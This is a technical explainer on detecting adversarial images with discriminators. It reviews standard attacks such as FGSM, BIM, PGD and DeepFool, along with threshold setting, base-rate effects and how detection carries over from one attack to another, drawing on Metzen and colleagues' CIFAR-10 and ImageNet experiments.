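# Detecting adversarial images with a discriminator trained on clean images and known attacks

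## What the detector is and how it scores an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, often by a change that people do not notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. It adds a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees the same panda.

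A detector is a second model that gives each incoming image a score. It leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas many other defences try to make the classifier itself harder to fool. If the score is above a set threshold, the system flags the image before anything acts on the classifier's answer. One common kind of detector is a discriminator, a model trained to tell clean images from the classifier's domain apart from adversarial images made with a known attack. The protected model is the classifier or other vision model behind the detector, such as one that finds pedestrians in a street scene. Attackers can use attacks that were not in the detector's training data, so its usefulness depends on how well it catches those attacks, as well as on how many clean images it wrongly flags.

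### The attacks, and how large a change they make

Developers train a classifier by computing how its error J changes with each of its weights θ, then nudging the weights to make the error smaller. The panda attack applies the same computation to the pixels. For an image x with true label y, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, and moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

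x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Each change is tiny, but there are many of them and they all push the total in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a weighted sum over n inputs whose weights have average size m, changes of size ε can together shift the total by ε·m·n. For a photograph, n can be in the hundreds of thousands. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

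These are the attacks that come up most often in work on detection:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the one-step attack above. It is cheap, and a recent account in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it understates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case.
- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats the FGSM step many times at a small step size. After each step it clips the image so that no pixel value strays more than ε from the original.
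- PGD, projected gradient descent, is nearly the same loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from many random starting points inside the allowed region, projecting back into that region after every step. It remained the standard benchmark attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label flips. Its changes were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on the large ImageNet collection of photographs.
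- The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change δ that still produces a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f drops to zero or below exactly when the attack has worked and c sets the balance between the two terms.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, alters few pixels but may alter them a lot. On handwritten digits Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, got the wrong digit they wanted 97% of the time while changing 4.02% of the input values on average.
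- A patch is a conspicuous pattern confined to one region of the picture, which an attacker can print and stick on an object. Printed glasses frames that fool face recognition are a close relative.

Perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make to an image, and a value of ε is meaningful only if the norm used to measure it is stated. Carlini and Wagner describe the three usual norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L₂ is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L₀ is the number of pixels that differ. The norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives 1 in all three norms. Shifting all 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 colour image by a single brightness level, which nobody would see, gives an L∞ of 0.004 but an L₂ of about 2.

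Detection figures for two attacks may also describe changes of quite different sizes. Kurakin and colleagues measure ε in brightness levels from 0 to 255. They tried values from 2 to 128 and then kept to 16 and below, where a viewer notices slight noise at most. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no fixed ε, since they search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

### From a pile of images to a score

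Building the detector starts with clean images from the place where the protected model will run, taken with the same cameras, resolution and compression. The builder then uses those images to attack the protected model. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) describe the simplest form of this method in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a classifier as usual, made one adversarial copy of every training image, and labelled the originals 0 and the copies 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, this produced 45,000 pairs. They then froze the classifier's weights and trained only the detector.

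Each adversarial image is paired with the clean image it was made from, so the detector cannot tell them apart by subject, for example by learning that attacked images tend to contain lorries. It can still learn a difference unrelated to the attack if the adversarial images went through a step that the clean ones did not, such as being saved in another file format, so both sets need the same handling.

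The detector's output for an image x is a number p(x) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the detector to make the cross-entropy as small as possible over all N images, where zᵢ is the label of image i:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ zᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given image. An adversarial image scored 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one scored 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate training.

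It is tempting to read p(x) as the probability that x is adversarial, and Metzen and colleagues do interpret it that way. This is right only in a narrow sense. With equal numbers in the two sets, the function that minimises the cross-entropy is

p(x) = a(x) / (a(x) + c(x))

where a(x) is how common images like x are in the adversarial training set and c(x) how common they are in the clean one. Both quantities belong to the training data. If the attack set came from FGSM, the score measures resemblance to FGSM images as against clean ones, and an image made in some other way may resemble neither. Hence the usual vocabulary: a seen attack is one whose examples were in the detector's training data, an unseen attack is one whose examples were not, and a cross-attack test trains on one attack and tests on another.

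The score also doesn't show whether the attack worked. Kurakin and colleagues state that none of their methods guarantees a wrong label. In a training set with one attacked copy of every original, the label 1 marks all the attacked copies, including some that didn't change the classifier's answer.

### Setting the threshold

The detector flags an image as adversarial if its score is above a threshold. The more careful practice is to set this threshold using only clean images, because the threshold that classifies the most training images correctly depends on the attack samples and their share of the training set. The user chooses a tolerable false positive rate α, scores a batch of clean images not used in training, and sets the threshold so that only a fraction α of them score above it. With 5,000 such images and an α of 1%, 50 would score above the threshold. *A General Framework For Detecting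 Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) uses this rule with values of α such as 0.01, and *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses it with an α of 0.02 on a detector for models that take in both images and text.

The 2026 paper says this ensures that the detector flags at most a fraction α of clean images. That is true of the held-out images, but only an estimate for new ones. With 5,000 held-out images and α = 1%, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.3%, and a change in the camera or the weather could shift it further. For the same reason, *PASA* (2024) measures the false positive rate again on test images, at thresholds meant to give 1%, 5% and 10%.

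Once deployed, the detector scores each new image, and the system passes the image, rejects it or flags it for a person to review. Metzen and colleagues suggest that in a partly autonomous machine, a flag could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human, with a warning that someone may be tampering with the input. They also note that users often see the classifier's output, but the detector's usually stays inside the system. An attacker may still learn about the detector. A detector-aware attack uses knowledge of both models to try to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score low.

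### Reading the numbers

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never raise it, so neither is informative on its own. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds, so it does not depend on choosing one. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

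*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports all of these figures for a detector that compares the model's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the AUC was 0.9950, and the chosen threshold gave a detection rate of 99.33% and a false positive rate of 1.73%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.8711, the detection rate was 95.27%, and the false positive rate was 20.27%. The detection rates were similar, but the detector flagged clean images nearly twelve times as often on CIFAR-10. A possible explanation is that the CIFAR-10 classifier was unreliable, with 78.3% accuracy on a sample of clean images, so its output varied even without an attack.

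The detection rate also depends on which images count as adversarial. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which covers the same method, normally uses "detection rate" for successful adversarial examples, meaning those that fooled the model. It groups failed ones separately, because catching them is a useful early warning, not a false alarm.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1,000,000 images arrive and 100 of them are adversarial. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 99 of the 100 adversarial images. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real. The meaning of the score also depends on how common attacks are. A p(x) of 0.99 means a 99% probability that an image is adversarial when clean and adversarial images are equally common, but the same evidence gives a probability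 of about 1% when one input in 10,000 is adversarial.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate in this example would have to fall to about one in 10,000. A test set of 5,000 clean images is too small to confirm that rate, because a detector that achieved it would raise an average of only 0.5 false alarms on the set.

Most published tests use equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, which the paired recipe naturally produces. In the feature-squeezing figures, the reported accuracy on MNIST, 98.80%, is the midpoint between the detection rate and the share of clean images let through, as it would be with an even split. The mix doesn't affect the detection rate, the false positive rate or the AUC, but it does affect accuracy and the share of alarms that are real. On an evenly split test, 99% of the example detector's alarms would be real. In the stream of a million, its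 accuracy is still 99%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. *Feature Squeezing* gives this reason for choosing the threshold by its false positive rate, with a target below 5%. Even that would mean up to about 50,000 false alarms in the million.

### Other things that go by the name "discriminator"

The term "discriminator" was used earlier for part of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains two networks together, a generator that produces artificial images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" there refers to the contest between the two networks and does not imply an attack on a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) similarly warn that "adversarial training" can mean either the GAN contest or the defence of adding adversarial examples to a classifier's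 training set.

A GAN's discriminator can also serve as the attack detector. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) uses it this way and sets the threshold to the average score of images made with any convenient attack, such as FGSM. The justification is that attacks which produce images in the same region of image space will get similar scores. That may be true, but it is uncertain whether different attacks do produce images in the same region. Setting the threshold this way also puts no limit on false positives.

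A clean-only detector trains without attack examples, so every attack is new to it, and it flags whatever looks unlike the clean data. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) describes about the simplest version. It reduces each clean training image to one number, finds the 5th and 95th percentiles, and flags any new image whose number falls outside them. But an unusual clean image is as likely to fall outside that range as an attacked one. These cut-offs flag 10% of clean images by design, which means 99,990 false alarms in the stream of a million.

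## Why learning one attack can leave another undetected

A discriminator's score only compares clean images with images from the known attack, so training does not determine how it will score images from an unseen attack. This is true even of a perfect discriminator with unlimited data.

### What an ideal discriminator learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the ideal discriminator in the paper that introduced GANs, and the argument carries over to clean and attacked images. Let π be the share of attacked images in the training set, with a(x) and c(x), as before, the densities of attacked and clean images. At any given x, the cross-entropy is lowest when the output y maximises

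π·a(x)·log y + (1 − π)·c(x)·log(1 − y)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(x) = π·a(x) / [π·a(x) + (1 − π)·c(x)]

which is the earlier formula for p(x), now with an uneven mix allowed. The log-odds then split into two terms:

log[p(x) / (1 − p(x))] = log[a(x) / c(x)] + log[π / (1 − π)]

The second term is the same for every image. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) proves that changing the mix therefore shifts all the log-odds equally and preserves the ranking of inputs. A threshold set on clean images shifts by the same amount, so the detector still flags the same images. Extra examples of the known attack may help a real network estimate the density ratio, but they don't change the ratio itself.

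Suppose a new attack produces images with a third density b(x). The detection rate is the share of those images for which a(x)/c(x) exceeds the threshold, but training included no images drawn from b. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator may be undefined where neither training group has any images. A real network still outputs a number there, but no training image determined it.

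The ratio can also be misleading even when it is well defined. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to separate healthy patients from patients with high blood pressure. If a new patient has very low blood pressure, the ratio strongly favours "healthy", because such readings are rare among healthy people but far rarer among people with high blood pressure.

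More data or a better algorithm would not remove the problem in general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn to detect data from unknown distributions for all possible distributions, so any guarantee has to assume something about the data that may turn up.

### One known attack in 100 dimensions

A simplified model puts numbers on this. Each clean input consists of 100 independent measurements with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The known attack adds 4 to the first measurement, x₁, and leaves the other 99 alone. Those 99 cancel in the density ratio, and what remains is

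log[a(x) / c(x)] = 4x₁ − 8

The ideal discriminator therefore looks only at x₁. For a false positive rate of 5% it flags every input with x₁ above 1.645. If a new attack shifts inputs by d units at an angle θ to the known shift, only the part along the known direction counts, and

detection rate = Φ(d·cos θ − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. The last column of the table gives the rates for a clean-only detector with the same false positive rate, for comparison.

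| Shift added by the attack | Discriminator trained on the known attack | Clean-only detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units, known direction | 99% | 29% |
| 4 units, at 60° to it | 64% | 29% |
| 4 units, at 90° to it | 5% | 29% |
| 4 units, opposite direction | under 0.000001% | 29% |
| 1⅓ units, known direction | 38% | 7% |

At 90°, the discriminator flags attacked inputs exactly as often as clean ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates equally, so the AUC is 0.5. A shift in the opposite direction makes attacked inputs look cleaner to the discriminator than clean ones, as with the low-blood-pressure patient.

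The 38% detection rate in the bottom row is low because the smaller attack leaves less evidence. *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests* (Janssen, 2000) gives a formula for the best detection rate any detector can achieve against a single known shift of length d. With a 5% false positive rate, it is Φ(d − 1.645), which is 38% for a shift of 1⅓ units, so training on the smaller shift would not have helped. Detectors for real images also miss attacks smaller than the ones they trained on. The 64% and 5% rates, by contrast, are low because of the training, since a detector built for either of those shifts would catch 99%.

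In a high-dimensional space, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. This discriminator would miss a 4-unit shift in a randomly chosen direction about 94% of the time.

### A detector that has seen no attack

A clean-only detector can flag the inputs that are least likely under the clean distribution. In this model, those are the inputs farthest from the origin, so the detector thresholds the squared length, which is the sum of the 100 squared measurements. Clean inputs have an average squared length of 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and 5% exceed 124.3. A 4-unit shift in any direction adds 16 on average, only slightly more than the standard deviation, and the detector catches about 29% of the attacked inputs.

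Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking inputs by their clean density, as this detector does, is also equivalent to using an ideal discriminator trained on clean data and uniform noise. Uniform noise is spread evenly over all possible inputs, so the attack density a(x) in the ratio a(x)/c(x) is a constant.

A 29% detection rate is low, but no detector can guarantee a higher one in every direction. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, recall the classical result that the squared-length test has the best worst-case detection rate against shifts of a given minimum length and unknown direction. The discriminator does better than 29% only if the new shift lies within about 74° of the known one. A random direction falls within that angle about 3 times in 1,000, so the argument for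 using the discriminator depends on new attacks resembling known ones.

The gap widens with the number of dimensions. If the 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 colour image behaved like the measurements in this model, the squared length would have a standard deviation of about 730, far more than the 16 added by the attack. The clean-only detector would catch about 5.2% of attacked inputs at a false positive rate of 5%. The discriminator would still catch 99% of inputs altered by the known attack, because the extra measurements cancel out of its ratio.

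*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows mathematically that clean density has another weakness. An invertible change in how the inputs are represented loses no information, but it changes the density at each point by stretching some regions and squeezing others. A suitable change can rank the inputs by density in any order, even when the density model is perfect. Clean-only detection therefore depends on choosing a representation in which attacks fall in low-density regions. A density ratio does not have this problem, because the stretching multiplies a(x) and c(x) by the same factor.

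Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured the same tradeoff on real data. They compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors also trained on one class of labelled anomalies, at the same fixed false positive rate. On data recording misuse of the cellular radio spectrum, adding one class raised detection of that class and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%, but reduced detection of two dissimilar classes by over 50%.

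The effect of training on known anomalies also depended on how similar they were to the normal data. When tops were the normal class in a set of clothing pictures, training on shirts improved detection of pullovers but not boots, and sometimes made boots much harder to detect. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, raised detection of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to 80% or more and did little harm to detection of other classes. Adversarial images are usually made to look like clean ones, so their case seems closer to that of the shirts. However, the detectors in this experiment also learn a description of normal data, which a plain discriminator does not.

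*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) tested detectors on coloured handwritten digits, counting red digits and the digit one as normal and everything else as anomalous. A classifier whose only training examples of anomalies were blue learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly. Its detection score over all anomalies was 75, compared with 98 for a detector trained on a broad collection of outside images.

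Lau and colleagues train on both known attacks and noise, adding uniformly random points to the known anomalies so that the density in the anomaly class never drops to zero. To pass, an input then has to be reasonably common among clean data, not just more common there than among the known anomalies. This improved detection in 19 of 24 unseen categories. On network traffic, the plain classifier scored 0.345 against unseen denial-of-service attacks, on a measure where guessing gives 0.431, and adding the random points raised the score to 0.793.

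For images, the random points in that experiment were in the feature space of a pretrained model. Uniform noise in pixel space looks like television static, and Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that separating photographs from static teaches a detector much about other kinds of images.

### Adding more known attacks

Training on more attacks widens the coverage, at a price. Suppose the builder knows m attacks, each adding 4 units to a different measurement, and flags an input if any of those m measurements exceeds a cut t. This is close to what an ideal discriminator trained on an equal mixture would do, because the largest of the m measurements dominates the mixture's density. Each extra measurement is another chance for a clean input to cross the cut, so t has to rise to keep the total false positive rate at 5%. It must satisfy Φ(t)^m = 0.95, and the detection rate for each known attack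 is

1 − Φ(t − 4)·Φ(t)^(m−1)

| Known attacks | Cut t | Detection rate for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 99% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 98% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 93% |
| 100 | 3.28 | 77.5% |

Having more attacks to detect only modestly reduces how often the detector catches each one. Even with a hundred attacks, it catches each far more often than the detector trained only on clean images, whose detection rate is 29%.

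But a hundred known attacks in 100 dimensions still don't cover every possible attack. An attack that subtracts 4 from one measurement is flagged just under 5% of the time. An attack that spreads its 4 units evenly, adding 0.4 to every measurement, is flagged about 18% of the time because no single value stands out. That is lower than the clean-only rate. Arias-Castro and colleagues compare these two rules in general and find that looking for one large value works much better when the change is concentrated in a single measurement, while adding up the squares works better when many measurements change a little.

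Trying to detect many attacks at once lowers the detection rate for each much more when the attacks are small. Janssen proves a limit on how far any test's detection rates can collectively exceed its false positive rate across directions at right angles. For a hundred such shifts of 2 units and a false positive rate of 5%, the bound implies that every detector catches at least one of them no more than about 21% of the time. The any-one-measurement rule catches each shift 14% of the time and the squared-length rule 9%, while a detector dedicated to one of these shifts would catch it 64% of the time. At 4 units the bound is too loose to rule anything out.

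### Where real attacks differ from the example

Unlike a fixed shift, FGSM computes a new pattern for each image from the classifier's gradient, so even a single attack pushes in many directions. In the extreme case, where the known attack moves every input 4 units in a new random direction, the ideal discriminator ranks inputs by their length. This makes it identical to the clean-only detector, with the same 29%. Real attacks fall between a fixed shift and this extreme because their patterns vary from image to image but share much of their structure.

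The angle between two attacks also depends on which features the detector measures. Two attacks that alter different pixels may both make an image slightly grainier, and a detector that measures graininess would catch both. Deep networks learn their own features, so the right-angle case in pixel space may be too pessimistic.

*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) builds a method on this hope. It argues that the noise distributions of all attacks limited by the same norm are close to one another. The method estimates the noise distribution of one common attack and keeps varying it during training, so that the detector learns the whole neighbourhood around that distribution. In the Gaussian example, however, two 4-unit shifts at right angles end up 5.7 units apart, farther from each other than from the clean data, so equal size does not guarantee that two shifts are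 close. The argument therefore holds only if real attack noise has more in common than its size.

There is some evidence that a detector trained on one attack can detect others. *FeatureLens* (2025) trained detectors on image features and tested them in 16 pairings with different training and test attacks, drawn from FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet. It reports substantial gains in detecting attacks not used in training. *KoALA* (2025) suggests that detection carries over less well between attacks that differ more in form. It classifies each image using two different measures of distance and flags the image if the two classifications disagree. Attacks that change many values usually disturb the measure that counts differences, while attacks that change only a few usually disturb the other, so a detector using only one measure would tend to miss one of the two groups.

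## A detector attached to the classifier's inner layers

An adversarial change too faint to see in the pixels must grow as it passes through the classifier, or the classifier's answer would stay the same. The inner layers are therefore a natural place to look for it. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence attached a detector to these layers and tested it on the attack used to train it and on attacks that were not in its training. The attacks are old now, but the results still show how much a detector's performance on other attacks depends on which attack it was trained on.

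### Where the detector attaches

The classifier was a 32-layer residual network, or ResNet, which got 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images right. Its layers turn an image into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Deeper layers have more maps and coarser grids. Metzen and colleagues tried five attachment points:

| Attachment point | What the detector receives | Works best for |
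|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 3 colour channels, 32×32 | |
| After the first convolution | 16 maps, 32×32 | |
| After the first group of blocks | 16 maps, 32×32 | FGSM, BIM |
| After the second group | 32 maps, 16×16 | |
| After the third group | 64 maps, 8×8 | DeepFool |

The detector was a small network with four convolutional layers that branched off the frozen classifier. It averaged its output over all positions in the image, so faint evidence from many places could add up.

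The tests used FGSM, plus L∞ and L₂ versions of BIM and DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, FGSM and the L∞ version of BIM could change each value by at most 1 to 4 brightness levels out of 255. The L₂ version of BIM was limited to changes with an L₂ norm of at most 20 to 80. Even a norm of 80, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is only about 1.4 levels per value, and people could not see any of these changes.

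For FGSM and BIM, Metzen and colleagues suggest that the best place to attach the detector is a layer that has fairly abstract features and keeps the image's full resolution. DeepFool was easiest to detect close to the classifier's output. This makes the attachment point hard to choose, because a builder doesn't know which attack will come. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, concludes that builders would need to train several detectors to cover different attacks and settings.

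*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) puts a detector on every intermediate layer and combines their outputs, which avoids having to choose one layer. Average accuracy over four common attacks was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another. More detectors mean more chances of a false alarm, so the builder has to set the threshold for the combined output rather than for each detector separately.

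### Accuracy on the attack it was trained on

Metzen and colleagues scored each detector by its accuracy on a mix of the test images and one attacked copy of each, where guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's own accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. Larger changes to the images lowered the classifier's accuracy more and were easier to detect. Judged by how well they fooled the classifier while avoiding detection, DeepFool was the strongest attack and FGSM the weakest.

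These scores put only a loose limit on the false positive rate. When half the test images are adversarial, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images let through, and the paper doesn't report those two rates separately. An accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0 to 20%, and an accuracy of 80% with one as high as 40%.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

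For the cross-attack tests on CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues set each adjustable attack to the smallest size that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Detectors trained on BIM worked well on FGSM, but not vice versa. Training on the L∞ version of an attack and testing on the L₂ version, or the reverse, reduced detection only slightly. Detectors trained on BIM also did fairly well on DeepFool, but those trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks.

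One likely reason for the difference between FGSM and BIM is that FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε. A detector can learn to recognize that uniform pattern, which BIM's repeated small steps partly break up. A detector trained on BIM has to rely on less specific features, which FGSM images probably share because both attacks follow the classifier's gradient.

Size mattered in a similar way. A detector trained on small changes worked reasonably well on larger ones made by the same attack, but one trained on large changes missed small ones. Some of this may come from the threshold and not from what the detector learned. In the 100-dimensional example, suppose each ideal discriminator flags inputs with a score above 0.5, the usual cut-off when measuring accuracy. The accuracies are then:

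| Trained on a shift of | Tested on 4 units | Tested on 1⅓ units |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 98% | 61% |
| 1⅓ units | 87% | 75% |

The pattern is the same as on CIFAR-10, even though these two discriminators rank all inputs identically. If their thresholds were set on clean images, they would flag exactly the same inputs. We can't tell from accuracy at a single cut-off how much of the asymmetry in real detectors would also disappear with thresholds set this way.

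The second set of tests used larger photographs from ten randomly drawn ImageNet classes, with 10,000 training images and 500 test images. The classifier was VGG16, an existing image network, restricted to those ten classes. All the detectors took their input from the layer after VGG16's fourth pooling step (pooling shrinks the feature maps). The table gives each detector's accuracy, with scores on its own attack in italics. The last column gives the highest false positive rate consistent with that row's scores.

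| Trained on | FGSM | BIM (L∞) | BIM (L₂) | DeepFool (L₂) | DeepFool (L∞) | False positive rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | *0.89* | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 22% |
| BIM (L∞) | 0.88 | *0.87* | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 24% |
| BIM (L₂) | 0.63 | 0.61 | *0.90* | 0.78 | 0.69 | 20% |
| DeepFool (L₂) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | *0.85* | 0.83 | 24% |
| DeepFool (L∞) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | *0.91* | 18% |

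Detection rates differ between attacks by more than the scores do. Every score in a row comes from the same detector and the same 500 clean images, so if the threshold was fixed, the false positive rate is the same across the row. The gap between two scores is then half the gap between the detection rates. The detector trained on the L₂ version of BIM scored 0.90 on its own attack and 0.61 on the L∞ version, so its detection rate fell by about 58 percentage points. It caught between 22% and 42% of the L∞ images. The detector trained on the L∞ version of DeepFool caught between 62% and 80% of images from the attack it handled worst.

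With a test set this size, sampling error on a score near 0.9 is about 0.02 either way, so scores as close as 0.89 and 0.87 are effectively the same.

Metzen and colleagues conclude that detection transfers best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. The table supports this for FGSM and the L₂ version of DeepFool. A detector trained on DeepFool scored 0.84 on FGSM, while one trained on FGSM scored 0.61 on DeepFool. The pattern is less clear for FGSM and the L∞ version of BIM, where the scores in the two directions were 0.84 and 0.88, so most of the asymmetry seen on CIFAR-10 was gone.

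The L₂ version of BIM does not fit the rule at all. Metzen and colleagues rated the L₂ attacks on CIFAR-10 as slightly stronger than the L∞ ones, yet on ImageNet the detector trained on the L₂ attack transferred worst. The two attacks made changes of about the same overall size, so size doesn't explain the poor transfer. VGG16 normally takes images with 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 2 levels, the L∞ attack's limit in this table, gives an L₂ distance of 776, close to the L₂ attack's limit of 800. The attacks distributed their changes differently, since the L₂ version can concentrate its change on the pixels that affect the classifier's output most.

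That agrees with the paper's hypothesis about why detection works, which is that attacked images move slightly away from natural ones towards a nearby boundary between classes, and that a detector can learn the directions of that movement. Many different changes would fool the classifier on any one image, so a detector trained on one attack can detect another only if the two tend to make similar changes.

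*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the asymmetry from a related problem. It tests five models that tell real from fake media, after training each to resist an attack. This differs from adding a separate detector, but it also tests whether resistance to one attack carries over to another. FGSM succeeded 7% to 43% of the time against models trained on PGD, the stronger attack. PGD succeeded 52% to 72% of the time against four of the five models trained on FGSM. The fifth, SRM, showed the opposite pattern. PGD succeeded only 8% of the time when SRM was trained on FGSM, but FGSM succeeded 40% of the time when SRM was trained on PGD. Training on the stronger attack is therefore a sensible default, but it can be the wrong choice for a particular model.

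### Why the two datasets disagree about DeepFool

DeepFool was a poor attack to train on for CIFAR-10 but the best one for ImageNet. Metzen and colleagues don't explain why, but the two experiments differed in several ways that could account for it.

The attachment point seems the most likely cause. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool detectors used the 8×8 maps near the output as input, while the other detectors used the earlier 32×32 maps, where FGSM and BIM were easier to detect. This put the DeepFool detectors at a disadvantage on those two attacks. On ImageNet, every detector used the same layer, so the comparison between training attacks is fairer.

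The choice of classes may also have helped. DeepFool stops as soon as the label flips, so the size of its change depends on how far away the nearest wrong class is. The ten ImageNet classes included palace, joystick, bee and dugong, which look very different from each other, whereas CIFAR-10 includes similar classes such as cats and dogs. DeepFool may therefore have needed more conspicuous changes on ImageNet, more like those made by other attacks.

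Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) found evidence in *SafetyNet* that the distance between classes matters. DeepFool more easily produced images that their detector missed when there were more categories, and it became much weaker when it had to push the label outside the classifier's original top five. If the same holds here, the detectors' scores on ten dissimilar classes are probably higher than they would be with a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

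Another difference is that Metzen and colleagues capped DeepFool's changes at 6 brightness levels on ImageNet, because they were sometimes visible without a limit. Training on the L∞ version may also carry over to FGSM because the two attacks change images in similar ways. The smallest L∞ step across a flat boundary moves every value by the same amount, as FGSM does, but with the size fitted to each image. The detector trained on L∞ DeepFool scored 0.89 on FGSM, the same as the detector trained on FGSM itself. This similarity between the attacks can't be the whole explanation, because it should have helped on CIFAR-10 as well.

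Lu and colleagues observed that DeepFool's small changes leave the classifier unsure of its wrong answer, and that pushing the confidence higher makes the inner layers look more abnormal. They therefore suggest also rejecting any image on which the classifier is unsure. On CIFAR-10, they rejected an image if the second most likely class had more than a quarter of the probability of the first. That rule alone rejected 7.22% of clean images. A looser version for ImageNet, with a cut-off of one half, rejected 10.98%.

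### A detector that failed to learn a detectable attack

On ImageNet, every detector but one reached at least 85% accuracy on the attack and size it was trained on. The exception, trained on the L₂ version of BIM at size 400, stayed at chance. A change of that size averages about one brightness level per value, but this doesn't necessarily mean it was too faint to detect.

But a detector trained on the same attack at size 1,200 caught the size-400 images with 78% accuracy, so a network of this design could detect them. Training on the size-400 images had failed to find weights that did so. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the optimiser got stuck on a plateau or in a poor local solution, and note that another attachment point or other training settings might have worked.

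This case is an exception, since training on small changes usually works better than training on large ones. An ideal discriminator would always do best on the attack it had trained on, but a real one first has to find the signal, which is easier when the changes are large. Starting training with large changes and gradually shrinking them might help. A detector that scores at chance, here or elsewhere, shows only that its training run didn't produce a useful detector, not that no detector could catch the attack.

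### Later detectors that read the inner layers

Lu and colleagues trained the Bosch design using an L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, again with a 32-layer ResNet, and tested it on other attacks. They describe it as easily fooled by attacks missing from its training data, a harsher assessment than Metzen and colleagues gave of detectors trained on BIM.

Their alternative, SafetyNet, discards most of the detail in a late layer. It records only whether each unit's output is above or below a threshold, or which of four bands it falls in, and compares the resulting code with codes from known clean and attacked images. SafetyNet performed about as well as the Bosch detector on the attack used for training, and better on other attacks. Lu and colleagues think the coarse code keeps the detector from relying on subtle features unrelated to whether an image was attacked. This suggests that some failures on unseen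 attacks come from giving the detector too much detail, which lets it fit patterns specific to one attack.

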